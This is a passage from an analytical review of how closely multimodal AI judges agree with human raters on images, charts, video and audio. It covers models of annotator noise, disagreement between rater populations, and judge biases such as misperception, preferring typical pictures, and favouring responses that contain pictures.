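The near-perfect scores for visual quality in *MJ-Bench* are weak evidence that AI judges share people's taste. Because aesthetics is subjective, *MJ-Bench* tests for defects instead. It takes a sound image and distorts a hand, limb or face, or blurs the picture to imitate camera movement or poor focus. A judge that always rejects the deformed hand may still disagree with people about which of two flawless portraits looks better.

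Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?*, asked what a photographer should change, a question much closer to taste. They collected 1,227 photographs from a Reddit forum where people ask for advice, each with three critiques by forum members. Nine models wrote critiques of the same photographs. Four AI judges then chose the more useful critique in pairs of one model critique and one human critique. The 600 pairs covered 100 posts and six of the models.

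Forum members wrote 54 words on average. The models were asked for 50–150 words and averaged 101–151. To see how much length mattered, the researchers also ran the comparison with model critiques of 30–60 words. The averages below are over the six models.

| Judge | Preferred the model's critique, 50–150 words | Preferred it, 30–60 words | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.7% | 71.0% | 17.7 |
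| GPT-5.5 | 72.2% | 60.5% | 11.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.0% | 53.7% | 7.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51.3% | 41.5% | 9.8 |

Shortening the AI critiques lowered every judge's average preference for them, but the strongest writers kept a clear lead. Together, the four judges preferred GPT-5.5's critiques to the human ones 94.2% of the time at the longer length and 86.2% at the shorter.

The judges disagreed most about the weakest writers. GPT-4o preferred the longer critiques written by two small models in 73% and 81% of pairs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 did so in 9–12%. Across all pairs, Claude agreed with Gemini 85.8% of the time but with GPT-4o only 52.4%.

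No person said which critique was more useful, so the study can't show which judge is closest to photographers. But GPT-4o and Claude give the same verdict on only 52.4% of pairs, and where they differ, at most one of them can match a given photographer. Leaving ties aside, their agreement rates with any one person therefore can't average more than about 76%. A developer who replaced one judge with the other would get different labels on nearly half the pairs.

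In another comparison, two annotators rated 150 of the pairs from 1 to 5 for how far the two critiques made the same points. They gave the same rating 31.8% of the time and were within one point of each other 73.6% of the time, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.43. The judges were within one point of an annotator 73.0–85.9% of the time, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.53–0.58 with the annotators' ratings, compared with 0.43 between the two annotators. But the judges were stricter, with mean ratings of 1.81 to 2.57, compared with 2.59 for the annotators.

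The judges matched people about as well as people matched each other on whether two critiques say the same thing. The judges also agreed closely among themselves on this, but they disagreed about which critique was worth more. One likely reason is that the models' critiques covered more topics. The models mentioned composition in over 97% of their longer critiques and mood in over 60%, while forum members mentioned composition in 48% and mood in about 11%. Some judges seem to reward a critique that covers everything, though a photographer might prefer two remarks about what went wrong.

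### Charts scored with detailed rubrics

AI judges agreed with people much more closely in a study where experts had spelled out what counts as good. *DV-World* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that make, revise and combine charts in spreadsheets and code. Experts spent about six hours on each rubric, revised it until they agreed, and tried it on the output of five models to avoid penalizing valid but unexpected solutions. People and five AI judges then applied the rubrics, which had over 3,000 items in all, to 210 tasks.

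| Compared with human scores | Weighted kappa, single items | Intraclass correlation, whole tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 0.903 | 0.932 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.821 | 0.850 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.815 | 0.842 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.801 | 0.844 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.791 | 0.831 |
| GPT-4o | 0.778 | 0.799 |

The choice of judge made little difference. GPT-4o, the oldest of the five, trailed the best by only 0.043 on single items, and the newer Gemini 3 Flash did no better than Gemini 2.5 Flash. This suggests that much of the agreement comes from the rubrics, since checking whether an axis has a label requires less judgment than picking the better chart.

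The material probably helped too, because raters agree more easily when quality varies widely. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge, five agents' overall scores ranged from 13 to 44 out of 100. On many tasks, a program also checked the chart's underlying numbers against a reference table, so the final score did not depend on the judge catching every wrong value.

The figures pool all the rubric items, so they don't show how well judges match people on any single criterion. Aesthetics carries between 15% and 38% of the rubric weight, depending on the task, and agreement on the aesthetics items could be well below 0.82 without being visible in the pooled figures. The scores are also for single outputs, and a judge that scores outputs well against a rubric may still struggle to choose between two charts that both satisfy it.

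### Motion, consistency over time and sound

Agreement between AI judges and people seems weak on natural motion and consistency over time. In MSBench, automatic scores for physical plausibility correlated only loosely with human ratings of individual videos, and in IsoVRBench, GPT-4.1 picked the intact clip over the reordered one just 59% of the time. Judges also did little better than chance on generated audio in Omni-RewardBench, though the criteria there cover more than sound quality. Ji and colleagues trained a judge to assess how well the parts of a mixed response fit together, and it matched annotators about two-thirds of the time.

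These results show that AI judges often do poorly on criteria that unfold over time, even when a viewer could determine the answer by watching the clip. However, none of the results includes a human baseline on the same items, and the judges are not the newest models.

### How people and judges combine criteria

Raters may not judge each criterion separately. A person who likes a response overall may also call it clearer and more complete without looking closely at either quality. Pu and colleagues measured this by correlating each rater's choices on six criteria with that rater's overall choice. A high correlation means that the choices on the criteria mostly repeat the overall preference.

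On understanding tasks, people kept the criteria fairly separate, so they might prefer one answer overall and still call the other more creative. The AI judges' choices on single criteria followed their overall choice more closely. The pattern reversed on generation tasks, where the average correlation rose by about 0.2 for people and fell for judges. The researchers attribute this to criteria that barely apply to the output, such as coherence in a soundtrack. On these criteria, people fall back on their overall preference, while judges answer "tie".

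Suppose a person and a judge both prefer response A overall on two tasks. On an understanding task, the person picks A on four of the six criteria and B on the other two, while the judge picks A on all six, so they agree on 67% of the criteria. On a generation task, the person picks A on all six, while the judge picks A on three and calls the others ties, so they agree on 50%. None of these disagreements come from a failure to see or hear something.

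On understanding tasks, an AI judge's labels on six criteria may contain little more information than its overall verdict. The same may be true of human labels on generation tasks, so some of the apparent disagreement there comes from people answering a question that hardly makes sense.

Judges are also less consistent on the vaguer criteria. When Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the same pairs four times, its choices were fairly stable overall and on relevance and trustworthiness. On clarity, coherence and completeness, its consistency score fell below 0.6, where 1 would mean the same answer every time. With choices this inconsistent, it can't reliably match people on those three criteria.

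### Which kind of criterion predicts agreement?

AI judges may struggle mainly with what is specific to pictures, video and sound, in which case they should match people better on modality-agnostic criteria than on modality-specific ones. Or they may do well in any medium when a person could check the answer against the prompt, the picture or a stated rule. The table sorts this section's results both ways, using the best judge where a study tested several. Guessing would give 50% in each row.

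| What the judge had to decide | Modality-agnostic | Checkable | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a short visual question | yes | yes | 87% |
| Unwarranted guess about a person | yes | yes | 95% |
| Prompt adherence in an image | yes | yes | 70% |
| Error in a long answer | yes | yes | 64% |
| General preference | yes | no | 69% |
| Accuracy about an emotion | yes | partly | 67% |
| Mean or harmless meme | yes | partly | 61% |
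| Distorted or blurred image | no | yes | 99% |
| Video segments in the wrong order | no | yes | 59% |

Agreement averages 73% in the modality-agnostic rows and 79% in the two modality-specific rows, so this division is not a useful predictor of agreement here. Checkability predicts it somewhat better, with averages of 79% for the fully checkable rows and 66% for the other three. But the checkable rows range from 59% to 99%, a spread three times as wide as the gap between the averages, and the rows come from different tests with pairs of different difficulty. The fairest comparison, within *Multimodal RewardBench*, shows the opposite pattern, with lower agreement on correctness than on general preference.

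How easily a criterion can be checked seems to predict agreement among people better than it predicts agreement between AI judges and people. Experts with a detailed rubric reached a kappa of 0.903 on charts, while two annotators reached an alpha of 0.43 on whether photo critiques made the same points. In *MSBench*, panels of five people were far more consistent about the type of cut between shots than about beauty.

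To match people on a checkable criterion, an AI judge has to detect the difference that decides the comparison. For example, a viewer can see that a clip's segments are out of order, but a judge that doesn't detect the order can't assess it. Developers can easily test for this by damaging good responses in one known way, as *IsoVRBench* and *MJ-Bench* do, and counting how often the judge picks the undamaged version. This method doesn't work for taste, because nobody can say in advance which version is better.

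## How much of the fall comes from people disagreeing with one another?

Annotators in *Align Anything* disagreed with one another more on the other seven tasks than on text. This would lower their agreement with an AI judge even if the judge did equally well on every medium. A simple model of annotators' mistakes gives a rough estimate of this effect.

### A model of annotator noise

Suppose each pair of responses has one preferred answer, the one most people would give after careful thought. Each annotator reports it with probability q and otherwise reports the opposite. Two annotators agree when both report the preferred answer or both miss it. A judge that picks the preferred answer with probability p agrees with one annotator in the same two ways:

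```
two annotators:           a = q² + (1 − q)²
judge and one annotator:  A = p·q + (1 − p)·(1 − q)
```

Researchers can measure a but not q, so they solve the first equation for q:

```
q = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2
```

In the agreement table from Ji and colleagues, people agreed with one another on 73.2% of text pairs (T2T) and 60.8% of generated videos (T2V). This makes q about 0.84 for text and 0.73 for video. A judge that is right 85% of the time on both tasks would then score:

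```
text:   0.85 × 0.841 + 0.15 × 0.159 ≈ 0.738
video:  0.85 × 0.732 + 0.15 × 0.268 ≈ 0.663
```

The AI judge's measured agreement drops from about 74% on text to 66% on video, even though it makes no more mistakes on video. The video figure is rough. If the 60.8% came from 100 pairs, sampling error alone could put the video figure anywhere from 55% to 72%.

### Majority labels and filtered pairs

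The drop depends on the kind of reference label. The table applies the model to the same judge.

| Reference label | Text | Video | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 73.8% | 66.3% | 7.6 |
| Majority of three | 80.2% | 72.6% | 7.6 |
| Majority of nine | 84.5% | 80.5% | 4.0 |
| Three annotators, unanimous pairs only | 84.5% | 81.7% | 2.8 |

Taking a majority vote of three raises both scores without changing the fall. Consensus filtering removes most of the fall but also discards 40% of the text pairs and 59% of the video pairs.

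Noisy labels are therefore unlikely to explain a large fall on a filtered benchmark. On Omni-RewardBench, which excludes items with conflicting preferences, GPT-4o's agreement with annotators, without ties, was about 14 points lower for generated videos than for text. Even if the benchmark's annotators had originally disagreed as much as those in *Align Anything*, noise in the remaining labels would account for only about 3 of those points under the label-noise model. The rest would have to come from the judge or from the video pairs being closer in quality than the text pairs.

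Disagreement among people can sometimes explain almost none of the fall. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 text responses, and the ratings from each pair of people correlated at 0.967 on average, so any large disagreement between an AI judge and those ratings would be the judge's error.

### How far to trust the model

The model treats all annotators as equally accurate, which does little harm. With a large pool, the results depend only on the average q.

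It also assumes that raters make mistakes independently. If annotators and the judge all favor long answers, this shared bias will make them agree on some pairs, and the formulas will overestimate both q and p.

The least realistic assumption is that all pairs are equally hard. *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) examined prompts on which three annotators failed to agree about two systems' images, and noted that both systems had produced relevant images. Such items are also hard for AI judges. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation, and how often a language model matched the human verdict depended heavily on how many of the five agreed. When all five agreed, the model matched their verdict 93% of the time on a yes-or-no version of the task.

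At the opposite extreme, annotators would always agree on some pairs (the clear ones) and choose at random on the others. Human agreement of 73.2% on text would then mean that 46% of text pairs are clear, and agreement of 60.8% on video would mean that 22% of video pairs are clear. A judge that is right on 85% of the clear pairs would agree with one annotator 66% of the time on text and 58% on video. Both scores are lower than before, but the fall from text to video is similar, at 8.7 points.

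In *AVENUE*, people agreed with one another on 71.1% of pairs and with the majority of twelve others on 79.2%. Given the first figure, the second would be 82% if every pair were equally hard, and 71% if people all agreed on some pairs and guessed at random on the rest. Real data seem to lie between these two extremes.

*TripScore* (2025), a study of written travel plans, applies the same model with three possible answers and includes a check. Pairs of experts agreed 71.7% of the time. From that rate, the equal-difficulty model predicts that all three experts would agree on about 59% of the pairs of plans, and they agreed on 59.0%. The coin-tossing version predicts 62%, which is also close, so the match is only modest evidence for the equal-difficulty model. The check wouldn't work with only two possible answers, because the pairwise agreement rate among three annotators would then determine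 how often all three agree.

The choice between these versions affects how close a judge appears to be to its limit. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) tests judges that read screenshots of simulated users at work, and treats human agreement of 0.724 as the ceiling. GPT-5.5, with a kappa of 0.591, reaches 82% of it. If 0.724 is the kappa between two people, it is the right ceiling only when people's answers on disputed items are random, with either answer equally likely. When all items are equally hard, a perfect judge agrees with a person more often than another person would, because it makes no errors of its own. Its kappa could reach √0.724, or about 0.85, and GPT-5.5 would be at 69% of the limit. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proves that when accuracy is the measure, the best possible judge always predicts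 the majority vote. A judge can therefore beat the human agreement rate without perceiving more than people do.

### The same words, read and heard

The model takes human agreement as an input, so it can't show whether the medium lowered that agreement. People can agree closely about video when the pairs are clear. For *UVE* (2025), annotators labelled only the pairs of generated videos they felt confident about, and when three other people labelled a sample, Fleiss' kappa was 0.803.

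*Same Words, Different Judgments* holds the content fixed, which is necessary to separate the effect of the medium from that of the material. The researchers took 100 exchanges, each with two possible responses, from PRISM, a collection of conversations between people and language models. They turned the responses into speech with a synthetic voice and randomly assigned 94 American participants to read or listen to them. Everyone read the earlier conversation. Participants rated each response on a slider from 1 to 100 and then chose a winner or a tie. About nine people rated each response in each medium.

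| | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of a single rater (intraclass correlation) | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| How often one rating picks the full panel's winner | 61% | 60% |
| Average error of GPT-4o's ratings, in points | 14.3 | 12.3 |
| Correlation of GPT-4o's ratings with people's | 0.693 | 0.698 |

The difference in reliability between the two media could be due to chance (p = 0.094), and single ratings were very noisy in both. If one person's rating is right about 60% of the time (q ≈ 0.6), a judge that is right 85% of the time would match that person on about 57% of pairs.

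The readers' average ratings and the listeners' gave the same winner on only 53 of the 100 prompts, but much of this disagreement is probably noise rather than an effect of the medium. When the researchers split each group at random on a subset of 30 prompts, the two halves of the same group picked the same winner only 54–56% of the time. Half a group is noisier than a whole one, so two full groups in the same medium should agree somewhat more often than that. Even so, we can't tell from the 53% how many preferences the medium changed.

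A statistical model of the individual ratings gives better evidence that some preferences did change with the medium. The model fitted significantly better when the effect of the medium could vary by prompt. One prompt asked for an interesting fact about fish. Readers preferred a response with three facts, 82 to 48, while listeners preferred one with a single fact, 91 to 58. One listener complained that the longer response "went off course". Longer responses got higher ratings in both media, but the effect was about 40% larger in text.

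The model of annotator noise doesn't cover this kind of change, because the preferred answer itself is different. A developer who judges spoken responses from transcripts could get precise labels, but they would reflect what readers want rather than what listeners want.

The AI ratings don't show the expected fall either. GPT-4o's error was slightly lower for audio, as the table shows, and the gap was about 6 points for both Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.5 Omni Flash. Most of GPT-4o's error came from rating responses about 10 points higher than people did in both media, which would not affect which response it preferred.

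Human ratings were also more consistent when an AI rated the two responses further apart, in both media and for all three models. In the fifth of prompts with the widest gaps in GPT-4o's ratings, a single person picked the panel's winner 76–78% of the time, compared with 49–52% in the fifth with the narrowest gaps. This is more evidence that some pairs are harder to judge than others, and that people and AI judges tend to find the same ones hard.

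Listeners in the experiment had to combine a written conversation with spoken responses, and they agreed with one another as well as readers did. But nobody had to relate a question to a picture or a sound to a scene, so the experiment doesn't show how well people agree when the answer depends on information from two media.

### When the annotators come from different populations

The model also assumes that everyone prefers the same answer. In *Jury Duty*, Lee and colleagues tested this assumption by generating matching American and Chinese images of the same concept, such as a celebratory meal. American and Chinese raters' scores for these images were almost unrelated.

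Annotators within each group largely agreed with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 for the Americans and 0.74 for the Chinese, so carelessness can't explain the disagreement between the groups. Both groups also recognized what they saw, since they gave nearly the same answers when asked how American or Chinese each image was. A smaller test with 60 real photographs found similar disagreement, so the generated images were not the cause.

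On American images, the six judges' ratings differed from the American group's by 0.87 points on average and from the Chinese group's by 1.10. On Chinese images, they differed from the American group's by 1.83 and from the Chinese group's by 0.94. The judges seem to share the Chinese group's tastes in Chinese food and clothes partly because they rarely give low scores. Even on images that the Americans rated 2 or lower, only 10–24% of a judge's ratings were that low. The Chinese group often gave the higher ratings on the disputed items, so a judge that gives almost everything at least a 3 will be closer to that group's ratings.

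Telling the judges to answer as an American helped somewhat. Showing them five rated examples did not help, even when Americans had given the ratings, and it slightly increased the judges' error against the American ratings of Chinese images.

Differences between groups can also look like noise. Suppose annotators judge video as carefully as text, with q at 0.84, but are split evenly into two groups that prefer opposite answers on 53% of pairs. Two annotators drawn at random would agree 60.8% of the time, the same rate as on T2V. A judge that is right 85% of the time by the first group's standards would agree with that group on 74% of pairs and with the second on 48%. The pooled figure of 61% would not describe its agreement with either group. Lee and colleagues recommend reporting agreement with each group separately for this reason.

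Demographic groups seem to explain only a modest part of the disagreement between raters. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) had 637 people rate how harmful 1,000 pairs of prompts and generated images were. The raters came from 30 groups defined by gender, age and ethnicity. Overall reliability was only 0.24, partly because the researchers favored images on which trained raters had split. Some groups had a shared view. Young Black raters, for example, agreed with one another 39% more than with outsiders, on a measure that corrects for chance. But for most groups, agreement within the group was within about 15% of agreement with outsiders.

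### Carelessness, taste and vague instructions

An annotator who skips half a clip, one who dislikes its colors, and one who reads "follows the prompt" strictly may all give the same minority label. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement noise when it comes from inattention or unclear guidelines, which researchers can fix, and signal when it comes from people's beliefs and experience. If researchers treat signal as noise and keep only the majority label, they discard a view that many people hold.

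In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined why people disagreed in two datasets of preferences between text answers. Differences over length were the most common reason, at 38% and 44% of the cases they examined. Ambiguous prompts accounted for 20% and 22%, and errors in the answers for 14% and 24%. Some cases had several causes. They concluded that individual taste or an underspecified prompt played a part in over 75% of disagreements.

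This probably underestimates carelessness, because the researchers inferred the reasons for disagreement from the prompts and answers, which don't show whether an annotator was careless. An annotator who chose at random between a long answer and a short one would look like someone with a preference about length.

Repeated labels give more direct evidence. Researchers show some annotators the same pair again after a delay, preferably with the order reversed, and count how often each person gives the same answer. Call this rate s, and let m be the share of pairs on which two people have the same settled preference. If slips are independent, then:

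```
a = m·s + (1 − m)·(1 − s)
```

The 60.8% agreement between people could reflect inconsistency, settled differences in preference, or both. If people also agree with their own earlier labels only 60.8% of the time, then m, the chance that two people share the same underlying preference, is 100%, and all the disagreement is inconsistency. If they give the same label again 90% of the time, m is about 64%, and most of the disagreement comes from settled differences. In the second case, a judge could learn to match the majority, but it would still disagree with the minority.

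In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two texts were on a five-point scale. When they repeated their ratings, the new scores were always within one point of the originals, but alpha between annotators was only 0.33 for similarity of meaning. The annotators seem to have had stable but different ideas of what counts as similar.

People were less consistent when judging ambiguous pictures. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), six annotators judged some of the same images again five months later. The correlation between their old and new answers was 0.788, compared with 0.673 between different annotators. If the annotators had differed only because each was inconsistent, the two correlations would have been about the same. Roughly two-thirds of the shortfall from perfect agreement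 between annotators therefore came from people's own inconsistency.

Repeats alone can't identify every cause, but other checks can narrow it down.

| Cause | Same person, same pair again | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | answer often changes | include pairs with an obvious answer and count the errors |
| Nearly equal responses | answer often changes | see whether the changes cluster on certain pairs |
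| Differing taste | answer rarely changes | ask for reasons, and compare agreement within and between groups |
| Vague instructions | answer rarely changes | rewrite the instructions and measure agreement again |

*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) warns that repeating pairs takes time and money, and that longer sessions make annotators more tired and careless. Annotators who remember their earlier answers will also look more consistent than they are.

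*VariErr NLI* (2024) had annotators review their own and each other's labels, after seeing the reasons for them, on 500 items that asked how one sentence relates to another. The reviews exposed errors that had looked like differences of opinion. But some items still had more than one accepted label, and the average after the peer reviews was 1.28 per item. On such items, a judge can give a correct label that differs from the reference label.

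## What goes wrong in the judge when it has to combine modalities?

AI judges sometimes pick the other response even when people agree on which one is better. Label noise can't explain these errors, so they come from the judge or from the material it received. Researchers have isolated several causes, usually by building pairs in which one response is wrong in a known way. Most of these experiments use pictures, so there is less evidence on video and sound.

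### Misreading the picture and trusting the text

In the magazine example, Gemini repeated the date "1 GIUGNO" from the answer it was judging, while GPT-4V read the date as 10 June. If the magazine does say 10 June, Gemini may have misread the lettering, or it may have been able to read it but relied on the answer instead. Park and colleagues call both failures perceptual judgment bias, and they designed a test to tell them apart.

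In one study, researchers took correct answers and changed what they claimed about the picture, such as a color, a number or a position, while keeping the reasoning plausible and the image unchanged. They counted an error when the judge scored the edited answer at least as high as the correct one. They also asked the judge a direct question about the picture, and attributed the error to misperception if it answered wrongly and to trust in the response text if it answered correctly.

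| Judge | Correct verdicts | Errors from misperception | Errors from trust in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.5% | 14.0% | 16.4% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 76.6% | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| Flex-Judge after extra training | 85.7% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

More than half of each judge's errors came on pairs where it had answered the direct question correctly, so better perception alone would not remove them. The split is approximate because a judge can guess the right answer to a direct question. A direct question also shows the judge where to look, whereas a judge comparing two long answers has to decide which claims to check. Some of the errors in the last column may therefore come from not checking the relevant claim.

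The extra training used about 3,000 items made by the same kind of editing. Each item had a correct answer, an answer with a wrong visual detail, and an answer with both a wrong visual detail and bad reasoning. The judge ranked the three answers and earned a reward for getting close to the right order.

| Ranking, best to worst | Reward |
|---|---|
| correct; wrong detail; wrong detail and reasoning | 1 |
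| correct; wrong detail and reasoning; wrong detail | 2/3 |
| wrong detail; correct; wrong detail and reasoning | 2/3 |
| wrong detail; wrong detail and reasoning; correct | 1/3 |
| wrong detail and reasoning; correct; wrong detail | 1/3 |
| wrong detail and reasoning; wrong detail; correct | 0 |

The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the judge rank the same three answers several times and compares the rewards:

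```
advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation
```

Four attempts with rewards of 1, 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 have advantages of about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so training makes the first ranking more likely and the last less likely.

This reward only lightly penalizes the error it is meant to correct. A judge that ranks the answer with the wrong detail above the correct one still earns 2/3, as long as it ranks the badly reasoned answer last. A judge that always ranked the badly reasoned answer last and ordered the other two at random would earn 5/6 on average without looking at the picture.

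Even so, training raised accuracy on the edited answers by 9 points. It helped much less on ordinary pairs from Chen and colleagues' 2024 benchmark, where agreement with people rose from 51.4% to 52.0% with ties and from 62.3% to 64.5% without. In a separate comparison, Park and colleagues trained the same starting model on 10,000 ordinary preference pairs, and agreement without ties reached 64.1%. Training on the same amount of edited data brought it to 64.4%, or 64.8% with the ranking reward. Most of the gain on ordinary pairs therefore came from training on preferences of any kind.

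Wrong visual details may decide only a few of the ordinary pairs. Or the judge may have learned to spot the kinds of edits used in training without getting much better at checking pictures in general.

(The trained judge's reported correlation with human scores, 0.466, is higher than GPT-4o's 0.439. But its results on the 14 datasets average only 0.350, while GPT-4o's do average 0.439, so the two overall figures don't seem comparable.)

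### Does the verdict depend on the picture at all?

Researchers can test this more directly by removing the image. When Chen and colleagues did so, GPT-4V still picked the same response as people on nearly 87% of pairs without ties, so a high agreement score doesn't prove that a judge used the image.

Swapping the picture is a stricter test. Suppose one photograph shows a red car and another shows a blue one, and two equally well-written answers each name one of the colors. The judge compares the same two answers with each photograph, so the right verdict reverses. A judge that ignores the picture gives the same verdict both times and scores exactly 50%, however good it is at judging prose. The same design works for sound, for example by replacing a recording of a barking dog with one of a crying child.

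Pu and colleagues may have accidentally tested a judge with one modality missing. GPT-4o could not take in sound and pictures together, so they used its audio version, which may not have seen the pictures, on the four tasks that involve both. Without criteria, its agreement with people on those tasks still averaged 54%, compared with 49% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 52% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which can take in both. The Gemini models showed no advantage from having access to both media. This is weak evidence, because the models differ in other ways and many of the human labels were ties.

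### Familiar pictures

A judge may also favor a picture because it looks typical. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) uses pairs of images in which the more typical image is the less accurate one. In one pair, the prompt calls for some animal beside a pond and a single small branch behind it. The correct image shows a cockroach and one branch, while the other shows a cat, a more typical animal, but gets the branch wrong.

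In every pair, the prompt names only a broad category, such as an animal, a vehicle or a person. The correct image shows a less typical member of that category, while the wrong image shows a more typical one but gets one detail wrong, such as the number, color or position of something in the scene. For people, "typical" means matching a common association, such as one between a nationality and wealth.

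Two vision models checked each image against its own description, and the researchers kept only pairs in which both images passed. Automatic image-quality scores were nearly identical for the correct and wrong images, so differences in quality probably don't explain the judges' errors.

Six annotators compared the images in 900 pairs. They agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.681, and their majority usually chose the correct image. The table gives the share of pairs on which each rater chose correctly.

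| Rater | Animals | People | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 91% | 86% | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 51% | 54% |
| ImageReward | 52% | 48% | 62% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 27% | 38% | 32% |
| CLIPScore | 25% | 28% | 32% |
| ProtoScore | 95% | 91% | 98% |

GPT-5 did little better than guessing on pairs that people found fairly easy. But each image was scored separately and ties counted as failures, so GPT-5 may have failed some pairs by scoring both images equally rather than by preferring the typical one. CLIPScore, an older measure of how well an image fits a text, gives fine-grained scores that rarely tie, so its 25–32% accuracy shows a consistent preference for the wrong image.

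Even a clear preference for the wrong image might come from an inability to count branches rather than from typicality. A judge that can't count them has to choose by whatever else differs, which here is the animal. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give the judge pairs of images that both show a cockroach and differ only in the number of branches. If it chose correctly on those pairs but failed when the wrong image showed a cat, typicality would be the likely cause.

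Roy and colleagues trained a scorer, ProtoScore, on 12,000 of these pairs, and it chose the correct image more often than people did. This result calls for caution because the correct image always shows the less typical subject, so a scorer could learn to prefer unusual subjects without counting anything. The researchers present ProtoScore as a first attempt at a remedy, not as a general replacement for other measures.

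The published accuracies imply that ProtoScore matched the human choice on about 84% of object pairs and GPT-5 on about 65%. ProtoScore nevertheless has a lower kappa with people on objects, at 0.178 against 0.265, which makes it look worse than it is. Its kappa is low because it and the human majority both chose the correct image so often that chance alone would produce about 81% agreement.

### When only one response contains pictures

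Judges show a much clearer bias when one response includes pictures and the other is plain text. This bias appears in the reasoning task in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, where some models draw pictures while working out an answer. The task's labels are unusually clear because only one response in each pair has both a correct answer and sound reasoning.

The table combines both kinds of error. The two same-format columns cover about 350 pairs each, and the other two cover about 150 each.

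| Judge | Both text only | Both with pictures | Only the better one has pictures | Only the worse one has pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% | 50% | 81% | 18% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58% | 52% | 85% | 12% |
| GPT-5 | 79% | 68% | 88% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 69% | 81% | 53% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 81% | 86% | 70% |

A simple model separates bias from ability. Suppose the judge picks the response with pictures on a share b of the pairs, whatever the quality, and is right with probability p on the rest. Then:

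```
only the better one has pictures:  b + (1 − b)·p
only the worse one has pictures:   (1 − b)·p
```

The difference between the two is b. For GPT-5, b is 49%, so its preference for pictures decides the verdict on about half the pairs. On the rest, its accuracy p is 77%, which is within the range of its accuracy on same-format pairs. GPT-5 therefore seems able to compare the reasoning in a sketch with the reasoning in a paragraph. For Gemini 3 Pro, b is 16% and p is 84%. For GPT-4o, b is 62% and p is 48%, so it shows no sign of telling good reasoning from bad even when pictures don't decide the verdict.

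Newer and larger judges aren't necessarily less biased. Gemini 3 Pro, the newest judge in the table, has the smallest gap, but GPT-4.1 has a gap of 73 points, compared with 62 for the older GPT-4o. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has no gap, with 43% in both columns, while the 72-billion-parameter version has a gap of 50 points. In the Gemma 3 family, the gap grows from 22 points in the smallest model tested to 71 in the largest. The small models were close to guessing on everything, so they may have had no consistent preferences.

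Averaging the two columns hides the bias. GPT-4o averages 49%, which looks like guessing, although it picks the response with pictures most of the time. A developer who trained a model on its labels would teach that model to add pictures whether or not they help. It is unclear why judges prefer pictures. They may do so because a response with pictures appears to contain more work, as a longer text does.

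### Evidence that never reaches the judge

Some errors begin before the judge considers anything. Many multimodal models take in a video as still frames at regular intervals. Suppose a judge receives one frame per second, and a hand in one of the clips bends the wrong way for a quarter of a second. A frame catches the flaw 25% of the time. If the judge picks the better clip whenever it sees the flaw and guesses otherwise, it will be right on 62.5% of such pairs:

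```
0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625
```

If the video were sampled at four frames per second, the judge would always be right, although its judgment would be no better. The same problem arises with audio recordings if compression removes a faint click that a listener would hear.

Researchers can measure the effect of showing the judge only some frames by varying the number of frames and tracking its agreement with people who watched the whole clip. They can also ask other people to judge from the same frames. If those people find a flaw that the model missed, the error comes from the model; if they miss it too, the error comes from the frames.

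Missing frames probably don't explain every failure on video. GPT-4.1 did little better than guessing on the reordered clips in *IsoVRBench*. The sampled frames would still show the wrong order if they included at least one from each segment, so GPT-4.1 may have received the evidence and failed to use it.

Converting a clip into words can also lose evidence. Pu and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro followed instructions poorly when it drafted checklists directly from video or audio, so they had it write a caption first and then draft the checklist with the caption's help. People selected the final points from that draft, so any detail the caption left out was unlikely to reach the final checklist.

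### Invented details and repeated errors

A judge can also invent evidence. In one case that Pu and colleagues examined, GPT-4o made up information that neither response contained and had trouble telling the material in the prompt from the responses. They offer this as one reason its agreement with people collapsed on some generation tasks when it had a rubric or checklist. On those tasks, it kept declaring a tie.

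This explanation fits editing tasks well, because the judge receives an original and two edits in the same medium. If it loses track of which is which, it may find the two edits equally good. The explanation fits text-to-image generation less well, because GPT-4o's agreement also fell sharply there, even though the prompt contains no picture to confuse with a response.

Detailed criteria don't always mislead a judge. On one question about a video, a judge gave a response 4 out of 5 for creativity, then 2 when it used a checklist. The second score was closer to the human rating.

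The order in which a judge sees the options also causes errors. Lian and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash reversed many of its verdicts on pairs of emotion descriptions when the order was swapped. Judging each pair in both orders exposes this problem.

Most other errors persist when the judge answers again. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* took up to nine verdicts per pair and used the majority. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose the most, from 71.3% to 72.5%, and the Qwen3-VL models didn't improve. If Gemini's errors had been random and equally likely on every pair, nine votes would have raised its accuracy to about 92%. Instead, it made nearly all the same mistakes each time.

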